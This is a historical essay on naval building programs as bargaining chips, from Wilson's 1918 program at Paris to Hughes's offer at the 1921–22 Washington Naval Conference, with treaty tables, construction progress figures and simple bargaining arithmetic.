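# Building programs as bargaining chips in the Washington Naval Conference

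## The conference, its ships and what a bargaining chip is

The Washington Naval Conference was a meeting of nine governments in Washington, D.C., from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922. On its last day the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting their battle fleets. When the delegates arrived, the American, British and Japanese governments already had building programs. A building program is a set of ships a government has authorized, whether or not anyone has started or paid for them. The American delegation offered to scrap fifteen unfinished ships if Britain and Japan stopped building too, and three months later all three governments had given up most of what they had planned.

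Why the offer worked is still disputed. One explanation is that the American ships under construction frightened Britain and Japan into a deal. Another is that all three governments were already unable or unwilling to keep paying for new ships, so the treaty only formalized a halt that was coming anyway. Maurer (1994), in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, observes that both supporters and critics of modern arms control have gone back to the conference for evidence.

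### Capital ships and tonnage

Capital ships were battleships and battlecruisers, the largest and most heavily gunned warships of the period. Battleships had thick armour, while battlecruisers carried guns of similar size but gave up some armour for speed. Most admirals expected a war at sea to be decided by a battle between two fleets of these ships, with cruisers, destroyers and submarines in support. Vice-Admiral Osmond Brock, deputy chief of the British naval staff, argued that if America had capital ships and Britain had none, Britain would lose.

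Leo Amery, a minister at the Admiralty, told Parliament in 1921 that the capital ship would stay the "kernel and pivot" of naval warfare until aircraft or submarines could take its place, according to The Dominion's *The British Naval Programme* (1921). Some officers thought this out of date. Two months later Admiral Sir Percy Scott called the building of battleships "an insane policy" in an interview carried in the Taranaki Daily News's *Large Firms Will Suffer* (1921). The Second World War supported Scott's view, but the governments of 1921 bargained on Amery's, and a program's leverage depends on what rivals think of it at the time.

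Navies measured these ships by displacement, the weight of water a hull pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. Heavier ships could carry bigger guns, thicker armour and stronger engines, so weight was a rough measure of fighting power, and it was hard to hide. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, told the conference that his naval experts considered capital-ship tonnage a fair measure of the relative strength of navies, because the number of smaller warships should be in reasonable proportion to it (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921).

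Tonnage took no account of a ship's age, however, which mattered a great deal in 1921. The British and German battle fleets had fought their only full-scale engagement of the First World War at Jutland, in the North Sea, in 1916, and three British battlecruisers had blown up. Designers afterwards put more armour on new ships, especially on the decks, because shells fired from long range come down steeply. New ships also carried larger guns. A post-Jutland ship is a capital ship designed or altered in light of that battle. An older ship might weigh nearly as much as a post-Jutland ship and still be at a serious disadvantage against it.

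HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in 1906, carried so many more heavy guns than earlier battleships that the older ships became known as "pre-dreadnoughts". Some of them were still among the ships Hughes proposed to scrap in 1921.

Figures in the Taranaki newspaper show how misleading a count of existing ships could be. Early in 1921 Britain had 32 capital ships of 811,050 tons, against 16 American ships of 435,750 tons. The same article reprinted a forecast from the London *Morning Post* that, if both countries kept to their programs, the United States would have 18 post-Jutland capital ships in 1924 and Britain would have one, the battlecruiser *Hood*. Britain would still lead in older ships, but Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the Royal Navy, argued that without new construction its fleet would fall behind the latest American and Japanese ships in quality.

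The forecast depended on the Americans finishing every ship on time. Capital ships took years to build, so those under construction in 1921 indicated what the balance of power would be in the mid-1920s, provided their funding continued.

### Who came, and what they signed

President Warren Harding's administration sounded out the other governments in July 1921 and opened the conference in November. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) lists nine participants: the United States, Belgium, Britain, China, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Portugal. Only the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan negotiated over navies because, Hughes explained, they mainly controlled the world's armament as a result of the war. Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Portugal came to discuss the Pacific and the Far East. Germany, whose fleet the 1919 peace treaty had already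 cut down, was not invited.

Hughes presided and led the American delegation. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, led the British one, which included representatives of Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, was Japan's chief naval negotiator. Hughes set out his proposal on the opening day, and the bargaining lasted until February.

*Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, lists every capital ship that each country could keep and sets a ceiling for the fleets that would eventually replace them. Tonnages below are in tons of 2,240 pounds, except the French, Italian and Japanese figures for ships kept, which the treaty gives in metric tons.

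| | Capital ships kept at first | Tonnage of those ships | Ceiling for replacement fleet | Ceiling for aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 182,800 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan give the ratio of 5:5:3. Many later accounts, including *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), instead give 500,000 and 300,000 tons, the figures in Hughes's opening proposal as The Spectator (1921) reported it that month.

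The fleets did not match the ratio at once. After some permitted building and scrapping, Britain would hold 558,950 tons and the United States 525,850. American and British officials could accept the gap because the British ships were older. For the same reason, *Capital Ships*, a news agency dispatch of 20 December from the Aust. and N.Z. Cable Association, described the two totals then under discussion as "equal in value", though they were also unequal in tonnage.

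No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. Britain kept the *Hood*, which was already over the tonnage limit at 41,200 tons. The limit protected existing fleets, since no signatory could make them obsolete by building something much larger. The three largest navies also could not bring their old ships up to the new standard. They could add up to 3,000 tons per ship for protection against air and submarine attack, but with one British exception they could not thicken the side armour or fit bigger guns.

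The naval holiday was a ten-year break in capital ship construction that ran from the opening day of the conference. With a few exceptions, no country could begin a new capital ship before 12 November 1931. Britain could build two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each, and the United States could finish two that were already under construction. Both allowances resulted from a quarrel over the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*. France and Italy could start replacement ships in 1927, 1929 and 1931. Any country could replace a capital ship lost by accident.

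Countries had to dispose of the ships they gave up, including unfinished ones. They had to remove each ship's guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and other fighting equipment within six months of the treaty taking effect, and sink it, break it up or turn it into a target within eighteen months. Each country could instead convert two of the hulls into aircraft carriers, which saved some of the money already spent on them. A government that later changed its mind would have had to rebuild most of these ships from the keel up.

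Cruisers and other smaller warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches, but the delegates did not limit how many a country could build. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to add fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* summarizes two further treaties from the conference. The Four-Power Treaty replaced the alliance between Britain and Japan with an agreement by the United States, Britain, Japan and France to respect one another's Pacific possessions. In the Nine-Power Treaty, all nine governments promised to respect China's territorial integrity.

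The naval treaty came into force on 17 August 1923. It was to last until at least the end of 1936, and a country that wanted to end it then had to give two years' notice.

### What makes a weapon a bargaining chip

A bargaining chip is a weapon or program that a government starts, continues or keeps in order to trade it for concessions. The government promises to stop if it gets the concessions and to finish if it doesn't, and both parts of that promise have to be true.

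A weapon that a government wants for its own sake doesn't meet the first half of the definition. The government is building the ship to fight or deter a war, and will give it up only for something worth at least as much. Most offers from a rival are worth less. A bluff doesn't meet the second half, because the government doesn't intend to finish the program, or can't, and hopes the other side won't find out before signing.

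The purpose of a building program usually changes over time. Congress authorized the American program of 1916 during a world war, to build a navy as strong as any other power's. By November 1921 the war was over, the German fleet had been scuttled at Scapa Flow, and Hughes was using the same American ships as bargaining chips by offering to scrap them. The original sponsors' aims are therefore weak evidence of what a later government would accept.

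Officials' labels for a program are also weak evidence. Scoville (1977), writing about nuclear weapons, complained that the bargaining-chip argument had become the most effective way to justify a weapon, especially one of doubtful military value. A former participant in the American-Soviet arms talks of the 1970s recalled in *The bargaining chip theory*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, that supporters had used the label for virtually every strategic weapon of the decade. Except for missile defenses, the weapons went into service anyway.

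### A small example with invented numbers

Leverage means the concessions a state can obtain because its rival fears what will happen without an agreement, so it depends on what the rival believes.

Country A is building a squadron of capital ships. Its rival, country B, would be 50 units worse off if A finished it. The units can stand for money, security or anything else B cares about, and the loss of 50 is what remains after B's best response, such as building its own ships. B thinks A will finish the squadron with probability *p*, so without an agreement B's expected loss is 50*p*. An agreement that stops the squadron for certain is worth that much to B, so B will concede up to 50*p* to get one.

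Suppose B's diplomats report that A's legislature firmly supports the program, and B puts *p* at 0.9. B will then concede up to 45. If they instead report that the legislature is tired of naval spending and may refuse to fund the program next year, B might lower *p* to 0.3 and concede at most 15. Doubt about the funding would then have removed two-thirds of A's leverage, even though the ships under construction are the same.

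A also has a minimum it would accept to stop building. Suppose the finished squadron would be worth 40 to A and would cost another 30 to complete. Finishing is then worth 10 to A, so it should accept any offer above 10 to stop. When B believes the program is solid, the two can settle anywhere between 10 and 45. When B has doubts, the range shrinks to between 10 and 15, and unskilled negotiators could easily fail to reach a deal.

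If the squadron were worth 90 to A instead of 40, A would want at least 60 to give it up. B would offer at most 50, so no deal would be possible, and A would be building the squadron because it wanted the ships.

The possibility of a bluff complicates any argument that credits the American program with the treaty. If the squadron's value is again 40 but the remaining cost rises to 50, A loses 10 by finishing the ships and would do better to cancel them whatever B does. But if B still puts *p* at 0.3, it will concede up to 15 to stop ships that A was never going to complete. A program can therefore win concessions even when its own government would have dropped it, as long as the rival doesn't realize this. Evidence that Congress had lost patience with the 1916 program does not by itself show that the program had no influence in London or Tokyo. Showing that would require evidence of what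 the British and the Japanese thought Congress would do.

The arithmetic omits several considerations. B may fear the worst case enough to concede more than its average loss. It may also look beyond this year's budget, since a rival that expects one appropriation to fail may still worry about the next. Costlow (2022), an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that American shipbuilding capacity helped bring Britain and Japan to the negotiations, even though Congress was using less of it than it could. And in 1921 Britain and Japan also had building programs to give up, so all three countries had something to trade.

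### Four questions to put to a building program

The example depends on a few facts that historians can look for in the records. The same four questions apply to each program of 1921 and to later weapons that governments have defended as bargaining chips.

1. How far had it got? A ship near completion costs little more to finish, and a rival has good reason to expect it. A ship on paper is cheap to abandon and easy to doubt. A government with no program at all has little to sell: France asked for a battle fleet as large as Japan's, and Maurer puts the weakness of its hand down to the lack of any major French program under way.

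2. Who would pay to finish it? Authorizing a ship and funding it are separate decisions, and different people may make them in different years. The answer shows whether the government could have carried out its threat.

3. What did rivals believe about it? This is *p* in the example, and it may differ from the true chance in either direction. The best evidence is what the other side's ministers and admirals wrote to one another before the deal. Recollections afterwards are weaker, though they can be suggestive. American officials told Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, that Moscow negotiated seriously over missiles in Europe only once it saw that NATO would really deploy its own.

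4. What was it traded for? A concession counts as the price of a program only if the rival would otherwise have withheld it. If the British or Japanese government had already decided to cancel a ship for lack of money, then the cancellation cost it nothing at Washington, however generous it looked in the treaty.

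## The American program as a threat at Paris in 1919

Before Hughes, President Woodrow Wilson tried to trade unfinished American warships for British concessions at the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, where the victors of the First World War drew up terms for Germany and founded the League of Nations. He secured an informal understanding that set no limit on either fleet.

### Why Wilson wanted a fleet equal to Britain's

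*Britannia, Columbia and the Struggle for Neptune's Trident* (2024) describes Wilson as a domestic reformer with no interest in military matters when he took office in 1913, and his administration at first asked for only modest sums for new ships. The war changed his mind about the navy. To cut off Germany's supplies, the Royal Navy stopped neutral merchant ships and seized cargoes that might reach the enemy. Wilson thought this violated American rights, but the British fleet was too strong for him to resist. *The Naval Battle of Paris* (Jones, 2009) reports that in September 1916 he said of Britain to Colonel Edward House, his closest adviser, "Let us build a bigger navy than hers and do what we please!"

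Congress had passed the 1916 program the month before, and some of its opponents already hoped to negotiate it away. Walter Hensley, a Missouri congressman who wanted the United States to disarm by example, had drafted an amendment to the naval bill that called on the president to seek a postwar conference to settle disputes and plan disarmament (Svonavec, *The "Little Navy" Faction in the House of Representatives*, 2008).

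Maurer (1994) argues that Wilson wanted naval equality as leverage to make Britain accept the League and share leadership of the postwar order. Wilson also wanted "freedom of the seas", the second of the Fourteen Points, his published peace terms of January 1918. Under it, neutral ships could have sailed freely in wartime unless governments acting together closed the seas to enforce an international agreement. Britain could no longer have imposed a blockade on its own authority, and the British believed blockade had done a great deal to defeat Germany.

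### The 1918 program

Wilson first used the fleet as a threat before the war ended. In October 1918 the Allies were deciding whether to accept the Fourteen Points as the basis for an armistice. He instructed House to tell them that if they rejected freedom of the seas, the United States would build the strongest navy it could afford. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, answered that Britain would "spend her last guinea" to stay ahead. Neither man gave way, and they postponed the question until the peace conference. Wilson later dropped it, reasoning that once the League existed there would be no neutrals left to protect.

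That same month his administration asked Congress for a second three-year building program, which would add ten battleships and six battlecruisers to those in the 1916 program. Gamble (1993), in *Decline of the Dreadnought*, counts 16 American dreadnoughts against 42 British capital ships at the end of the war. The 1916 program was already set to give the Americans a lead in modern ships, and the 1918 program would have doubled the number of new ships.

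The 1918 program fits the definition of a bargaining chip unusually well. It included a clause allowing Wilson to cancel it if he reached a diplomatic agreement. Josephus Daniels, the secretary of the navy, told a congressional committee that Wilson wanted the program authorized to help him at the peace conference. In January 1919 Wilson wrote from France that the program was "essential to our purpose here", and said he would accept a proviso postponing the contracts if the conference agreed to reduce armaments.

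Admiral William Benson was the head of the American navy and Wilson's naval adviser in Paris. Jones quotes Benson's biographer, Mary Klachko, who wrote that House and Wilson regarded the program mainly as a diplomatic bargaining chip, while Benson wanted the ships. Wilson was therefore willing to trade the program away in negotiations with the British, but Benson was not.

In February 1919 the Admiralty advised the War Cabinet that any American program aimed at supremacy was certainly a bluff. It noted that the Republicans, who now controlled Congress, disliked the program, but warned that clumsy British pressure might stir up enough national feeling to force the ships through, even if Wilson did not really want them. Walter Long, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, was more cautious. He told Lloyd George that the Americans might be bluffing but that Britain could not assume so. In the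 terms of the earlier example, the British put *p* well below one but thought their own behaviour could raise it.

### The quarrel in Paris

Lloyd George replied with a threat of his own. Wilson needed the Senate's consent to the peace treaty, so he wanted the League's covenant, its founding document, to protect the Monroe Doctrine, the long-standing American claim that European powers should keep out of the affairs of the Americas. Two of Lloyd George's assistants had advised him to accept the League only in return for a naval agreement. On 26 March, as Gamble recounts, Lloyd George ordered Lord Robert Cecil, his negotiator on the League, to veto the Monroe Doctrine amendment. He told Cecil he was anxious to make the Americans give up building against Britain.

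The naval leaders then made matters worse. Admiral Rosslyn Wemyss, the professional head of the Royal Navy, called on Daniels at his hotel and demanded to know why the United States was enlarging its fleet and how large it meant the fleet to become. Benson arrived and lost his temper, and Daniels later wrote that he had feared a fight. When Long met the two Americans, Benson asked him whether Britain intended to remain supreme at sea at all hazards. After some thought, Long said, "Well, Admiral, that is about the size of it." Benson replied that such a policy would mean war between the two countries.

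It is unclear how seriously to take the American threat. Gleason (2012), in *From Associates to Antagonists*, dates the first American discussions of a war plan against the British Empire to 1919 and argues that they reflected real distrust. Other historians regard the resulting plan as little more than a staff exercise. The Admiralty had called war with the United States "unthinkable" in its February paper.

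Wilson took the dispute away from the admirals. On 1 April Lloyd George told Daniels over breakfast that the Americans ought to stop work on their warships if they believed in the League. Daniels answered that the United States could not accept limits until the League existed. He added that it needed a larger navy than Britain's because it had to defend both the Western Hemisphere and its Pacific possessions. Five days later Wilson prepared to sail home. Jones suspects this was a negotiating trick, though Wilson was also in a dispute with the French over the Rhineland.

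Cecil and House worked out a compromise by letter. On 8 April Cecil asked whether the United States could abandon or modify its new program once the peace treaty was signed, and suggested that the two governments consult each year about their navies. House replied the next day, with Wilson's approval, that the 1916 program could not be changed but that the administration would readily give up the 1918 one, which Congress had not authorized. Lloyd George still wanted a formal limit, but on 10 April he settled for two further assurances, that the United States did not intend to compete with Britain at sea and that it would delay the 1916 ships it had not yet begun.

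### What each side gave up

| | Outcome of the April 1919 understanding |
|---|---|
| 1918 program | Wilson agreed to drop it, and withdrew his support in May |
| 1916 ships under construction | Work continued |
| 1916 ships not yet begun | House promised a delay |
| Monroe Doctrine amendment | Lloyd George stopped blocking it |
| Formal limit on American building | Britain did not get one |
| American recognition of British supremacy | Britain did not get it |
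| Freedom of the seas | Wilson had already given it up, and Britain kept its right of blockade |

Historians disagree about how long the delay lasted. Gamble says it lasted until the Germans signed the peace treaty that June. Jones says it lasted until Britain and the United States reached a naval agreement, which would have meant almost three years. Either way, it did not stop the program. Goldstein (1994) counts seven American battleships and six battlecruisers under construction before the Washington Conference.

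Giving up the 1918 ships was the Americans' most advertised concession and their smallest. Nobody had started the ships, Congress had not authorized them, and Jones thinks the threat lost credibility once it became apparent that the Senate would refuse. Daniels himself had suggested during the March talks that the League might make the program superfluous. On this reading, Wilson traded a bluff for British support for the League and kept the ships that mattered.

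Britain would probably have supported the League without the threat. Jones argues that no European power was keener on Wilson's ideas, and that Wilson could have taken British backing for most of his agenda for granted if he had not started a naval competition. He cites the historian Seth Tillman, who found no evidence that the threat changed Britain's basic position. Lloyd George held up the League because of American building, so Wilson gained very little in exchange for the program, since the trade removed an obstacle that the program had helped to create.

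This argument is stronger against the 1918 program than against American building as a whole. Britain had been uneasy about the 1916 program since its passage, and Lloyd George would have had reason to seek limits on it even if Wilson had never asked for more ships. Having the 1918 program to give up may have helped Wilson keep the 1916 one. Daniels called the result a draw, and most historians have agreed. *Post-war*, an account by the American navy's own Naval History and Heritage Command, concludes that the compromise left nobody entirely satisfied.

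A related bargain over the captured German fleet also fell through. In March the British, French and American negotiators had agreed to divide it, on condition that Britain, Japan and the United States sank their shares. Lloyd George had understood that the Americans would in return stop building warships to compete with Britain. When it became clear that they had not promised this, Long warned that Britain might have to put its share into service. The dispute ended on 21 June, when the German crews scuttled the ships.

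### Britain tries restraint

Britain had meanwhile been trying restraint. At the end of the war it had four *Hood*-class battlecruisers under construction, and it cancelled all but the *Hood*. Maurer describes this as a unilateral step that British leaders hoped would lead the Americans to slow their own building.

Money was also a reason for the Admiralty's decision to stop work on the battlecruisers. Gamble reports that the Admiralty learned in December 1918 that its unlimited wartime credit would run out the following March, after which it would need Treasury approval to spend money on new warships. Britain could reasonably hope for an American response, but it was seeking recognition for a saving it had its own reasons to make.

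The Americans did not see much restraint either. Later in 1919, Wilson's adviser House reported to the president from England that liberals there were questioning the government about its large naval estimates (*Colonel E. M. House to President Wilson*). Ministers had answered that it would be wasteful not to finish ships already on the slipways. House did not believe them. "The truth is this new construction is because of us," he wrote, "and for no other reason." He sent this letter only months after Britain had given up three of its most powerful ships.

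The same letter describes how the British government came to approach Lord Grey, foreign secretary until 1916, about going to Washington. The government wanted to settle naval building with the Americans first, then Ireland and the League. Grey refused to become a regular ambassador but would consider a special mission. He told House that Britain should never build against the United States, however many ships the Americans started. Britain would remain free to build against any European power, and the Americans could build against Japan as they liked. He thought war between the two countries inconceivable and admitted that the United States could outbuild Britain in any case.

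This was a generous assurance of friendship, but it left Grey with little to bargain with, since the Americans could finish the 1916 program without worrying about a British response. House added, however, that Grey's view was that of the liberals, not the conservatives or the navy, so Washington could not be sure that British policy would follow it.

Grey served in Washington during the second half of 1919. He advised London to keep its naval estimates moderate "in the expectation that example set by us will be followed here". Lloyd George also expected the Americans to reciprocate, but they did not. Wilson ruined his health that autumn on a speaking tour for the League, which the United States never joined. Grey went home without an agreement, and work on the 1916 ships continued.

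### Why neither approach produced a treaty

In 1919, Lloyd George insisted on a superior British fleet, while Daniels and Benson insisted on the American right to an equal one, so no ratio could have satisfied both governments. Their positions became compatible in March 1920, when, as Gamble notes, the British government announced that it would maintain a navy at least equal to any other. An American fleet of the same size would not violate that standard.

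Wilson also kept the ships that Britain most wanted to stop out of the bargain. He gave up the 1918 program, which the Admiralty already doubted would be built, and kept the 1916 one. Hughes offered to trade the 1916 program itself, and much of it was under construction by then, so an Admiralty official who had dismissed Wilson's offer as a bluff had less reason to dismiss Hughes's.

Britain's bargaining position was weak too. It had cancelled the *Hood*'s sisters and had no new capital ships to offer in return, so Lloyd George bargained with his support for the League. Wilson valued that support, but it was of no use with the Harding administration, which took office in March 1921 with the United States outside the League. By then Britain had reluctantly decided to resume building, so it could offer to stop.

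The Paris talks also left out Japan. Daniels had given the Pacific as one reason for the American fleet, and Grey was content for the Americans to build against the Japanese without limit, so an agreement between Britain and the United States alone would have left much of the American case for building intact. Britain's alliance with Japan was due for renewal in 1921, and Goldstein argues that this deadline, the change of president and a conference of the Empire's prime ministers forced London to rethink its position. Japan was present when Hughes made his offer that November.

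## How much of the American program had been built by November 1921

When Hughes offered to scrap fifteen unfinished capital ships, three of them were well over half built and could have joined the fleet by 1923. The other twelve were far less advanced but more alarming, because each would have been larger than any warship then afloat.

### Why the ships were late

Congress authorized the 1916 program in the Naval Appropriations Act for the financial year 1917. The Wilson administration had asked for several years of shipbuilding at once so that the navy would not have to fight for ships every year, and Svonavec notes that no administration had tried this before. The House first passed a one-year plan with five battlecruisers and no battleships. Senators who favoured a big navy then restored the administration's list and shortened the schedule from five years to three. The final act covered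 nearly 200 vessels, at an expected cost of more than $500 million.

Lemuel Padgett, who chaired the House naval committee, had doubted that one Congress could legally commit later ones to such a plan. In practice, the act authorized the navy to build the ships, but the navy still needed new funding for them every year.

The United States entered the war in April 1917, when German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them. Battleships were of little use against submarines. The navy needed destroyers to escort convoys, but it didn't have enough even for its own fleet. A navy history reproduced by the Destroyer History Foundation gives the usual estimate as four to six destroyers for each capital ship. At the beginning of 1917 the navy had 42 battleships, so it needed at least 168 destroyers, but it had only 59, including those still under construction.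 The 50 destroyers in the 1916 program were barely enough for the program's own capital ships.

Congress authorized another 250 destroyers in 1917. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, 63 of the 300 destroyers authorized in 1916 and 1917 were still unfinished in December 1920. At that date the Americans had not finished any of the sixteen capital ships.

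Merchant ships competed with the warships for steel and labour. Underwood's *Professional Notes*, a 1921 digest for American naval officers, reprinted a press estimate that the government's merchant fleet had cost $3 billion, about six times the original estimate for the 1916 program. By the end of May 1921, 684 American steel merchant ships were idle.

The battleships fell years behind schedule. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47)*, the New York Shipbuilding Corporation began the battleship *Washington* on 30 June 1919, the last day of the program's third financial year. Builders had started only two of the other fifteen capital ships by then and began the rest in 1920 and 1921.

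### The three classes

The four *Colorado*-class battleships were the smallest and slowest ships in the program. Each displaced 32,600 tons, carried eight 16-inch guns and could make 21 knots. They were essentially the previous American battleship design with larger guns.

The six *South Dakota*-class battleships were a much bigger step. Each would have displaced 43,200 tons, with thick armour, a speed of 23 knots and twelve 16-inch guns of a more powerful model.

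The six *Lexington*-class ships were the first American battlecruisers. *U.S. Navy* (Wanganui Herald, 1920), a press cable on a Navy Department report, gave their displacement as 43,500 tons. They were to carry eight 16-inch guns at about 33 knots, roughly ten knots faster than the *South Dakotas*. The navy had first designed them with 14-inch guns and very thin armour. The wartime delay gave its designers time to study Jutland, and they accepted a slightly lower speed in exchange for larger guns and thicker armour. The armour was still thin by battleship standards.

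Maurer judges twelve ships of the 1916 program roughly comparable to the *Hood*, and thinks they would have distinctly outclassed the British battle fleet. Judging by their size, these must be the *South Dakotas* and the *Lexingtons*. They would have carried 120 of the 144 16-inch guns on the fifteen ships that Hughes offered to scrap.

### How far each ship had got

The Navy Department reported progress every month. The report that Underwood reprinted covers work up to 1 July 1921, a little over four months before the conference opened. For each ship, it gives one percentage for all work, which evidently includes parts made but not yet fitted, and another for work on the ship itself.

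| Ship | Class | All work, 1 June (%) | All work, 1 July (%) | On the ship, 1 July (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Maryland* | *Colorado* | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| *Colorado* | *Colorado* | 73.1 | 75.4 | 73.5 |
| *Washington* | *Colorado* | 65.0 | 67.3 | 60.8 |
| *West Virginia* | *Colorado* | 54.1 | 57.0 | 48.2 |
| *North Carolina* | *South Dakota* | 32.3 | 35.8 | 26.6 |
| *South Dakota* | *South Dakota* | 30.5 | 32.2 | 25.7 |
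| *Indiana* | *South Dakota* | 28.0 | 29.8 | 22.7 |
| *Iowa* | *South Dakota* | 23.0 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
| *Montana* | *South Dakota* | 24.4 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| *Massachusetts* | *South Dakota* | 6.4 | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| *Saratoga* | *Lexington* | 22.4 | 24.2 | 15.4 |
| *Lexington* | *Lexington* | 18.7 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| *Constellation* | *Lexington* | 10.5 | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| *Constitution* | *Lexington* | 7.7 | 9.2 | 5.7 |
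| *United States* | *Lexington* | 7.7 | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| *Ranger* | *Lexington* | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Lists from the period often show eleven American battleships under construction instead of ten, because they include the *California*, which Congress had authorized in 1915. Goldstein's count of seven matches the number Hughes described as still being built on the slipways. Two more, the *Colorado* and the *Washington*, were already afloat.

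Hughes told the conference that the navy had completed one battleship, the *Maryland*, and that construction of some of the others was "from 60 to over 80 per cent" done. The July figures support this range for only three ships. At June's rate of progress, the *Colorado* would have reached about 85 percent by 12 November and the *West Virginia* about 70. The *Washington* must have been between 67 and 76 percent complete, since it stood at 75.9 when work stopped the following February.

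None of the other twelve ships was close to the range Hughes gave. Even if work had continued at June's rate, only one of them, the *North Carolina*, would have been half built when he spoke. The simple average for all fifteen ships on 1 July was 29 percent. A delegate who heard only the speech could easily have thought the program was further along.

The navy had favoured its smaller ships. All ten light cruisers of the 1916 program were at least 39 percent complete in July, and the most advanced was 93 percent complete. The navy had only four destroyers left under construction.

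### How long the rest would have taken

Maurer estimates that the *Colorado*, *Washington* and *West Virginia* might have been ready within another 18 months. He also thinks that, with another year's work, five *South Dakotas* and two battlecruisers would probably have been more than half complete. He bases this on the completion figures in the *Navy Yearbook* for 1920–1921 and assumes that each ship would have advanced by a further 20 or 25 percentage points in that year.

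The assumption fits the pace of June 1921, when the fifteen ships advanced by an average of two percentage points, or 24 a year. But the *Washington* gained only 8.6 points between 1 July 1921 and 8 February 1922, or about 14 a year. If the other ships had progressed at that rate, only the *North Carolina* and the *South Dakota* would have been more than half complete by November 1922, and neither battlecruiser would have been halfway.

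The *Washington*'s slow progress is not conclusive, because after Hughes's speech its builders had good reason to expect cancellation. Work might have sped up again if the conference had failed. But Maurer's estimate requires the navy to return to its early-summer pace and hold it for a year, and he notes that the rate of construction depended on the money available. The *Colorado* and the *West Virginia*, which the United States eventually kept, did not enter service until August and December 1923, 22 and 25 months after the conference opened, though there was little reason to hurry once the naval race was over.

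Official forecasts for the battlecruisers slipped. In August 1920 the Navy Department expected the number of American dreadnoughts to rise from 19 to 35 by 1923, apparently counting all sixteen ships of the 1916 program. Six months later the Admiralty told Rear-Admiral Adair, a member of Parliament, that it expected the American battlecruisers to be finished around the end of 1924, with the *Ranger* perhaps later, but that no accurate forecast was possible (Hansard 1921).

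Even the end of 1924 looks optimistic compared with the July return. The *Constitution* and the *United States* would have had to advance nearly 50 percent faster than they did in June to be ready by then. At June's rate, they would have taken until the middle of 1926. Work on a large ship often speeds up once the hull has taken shape, so the Admiralty's date was not impossible, but the *Morning Post*'s forecast for 1924 left no room for delay.

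### The money spent and the money still to find

Hughes put spending on the fifteen unfinished ships at more than $330 million, about two-thirds of the 1916 estimate for the whole program of nearly 200 vessels. Prices had risen during the war, and the largest ships had grown.

He gave the figure to show how much the United States was prepared to sacrifice. It is less useful for judging the strength of the American threat, because the money had already been spent whether or not the navy finished the ships. The cost of the remaining work was what mattered to a government deciding whether to continue, and to a rival guessing at that decision.

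Hughes did not say how much it would cost to finish the fifteen ships, and the completion figures are a poor basis for an estimate. By November the ships were on average about a third complete. If spending had kept exact pace with construction, finishing them would have cost about twice what had already been spent, or some $660 million. The actual cost would probably have been a good deal lower, because builders buy steel, machinery and guns long before they fit them. Most of the money would have gone to the *South Dakotas* and the *Lexingtons*, which were larger and less complete than the others.

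### What the ships were worth as a threat

The *Colorado*, *Washington* and *West Virginia* were a credible but limited threat. They needed relatively little more money, so a foreign government had good reason to expect the United States to finish them. Their 16-inch guns mattered because Britain had none at sea. But the three ships would have added only 24 of these guns and were no faster than the battleships the United States already had, so they would not have transformed the naval balance by themselves.

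The *South Dakotas* were probably the most valuable bargaining chips in the program. They would have carried 72 heavy guns, half the total on the fifteen ships. Five of the six were more than a quarter complete in July, which was enough for foreign observers to take them seriously, but most of the money needed to build them had not yet been spent.

The battlecruisers are harder to value. The American navy had no ships of the kind, and at 33 knots the *Lexingtons* could have caught almost any ship they could beat. Builders had made real progress on the *Saratoga* and the *Lexington*. The other four battlecruisers, like the battleship *Massachusetts*, were so little advanced that the navy could have dropped them almost as easily as ships that existed only on paper. Yet after dining with Harding in October 1921, Senator Henry Cabot Lodge wrote in his diary, quoted by Maurer, that the president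 felt "very strongly about having our six battle cruisers built". A rival who looked only at the state of the hulls would have underestimated the chance that the administration would try to finish the ships.

Foreign admirals do not seem to have distinguished closely between ships at different stages of construction. In December 1920 Beatty told the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the British cabinet on strategy, that the incoming Harding administration could hardly be expected not to finish ships already laid down, meaning those whose keels had been started. He apparently thought such ships were likely to be completed, so even one that was 5 or 10 percent built could matter somewhat to the British government. However, he was speaking of the administration's intentions, and Congress controlled the money.

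The closer a ship is to completion, the more rivals fear it and the more its owner should demand to stop building it. Suppose a ship is worth 40 to country A and costs 40 to build, with the spending spread evenly over the work. When the ship is one-tenth complete, A still has to spend 36, so it gains only 4 by finishing and should accept any offer above 4 to stop. When the ship is three-quarters complete, A has only 10 left to spend and should hold out for more than 30.

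As in the earlier example, country B would lose 50 if A finished the ship. If B puts the chance that A will finish at 0.3 early on and 0.9 later, the range for a deal rises from 4–15 to 30–45. But B would have to give up much more in the later deal, and may not have that much to offer. If waiting raises B's estimate by less, there may be no deal that both would accept. At a chance of 0.5, for example, B would offer at most 25 for a ship that A would not give up for less than 30.

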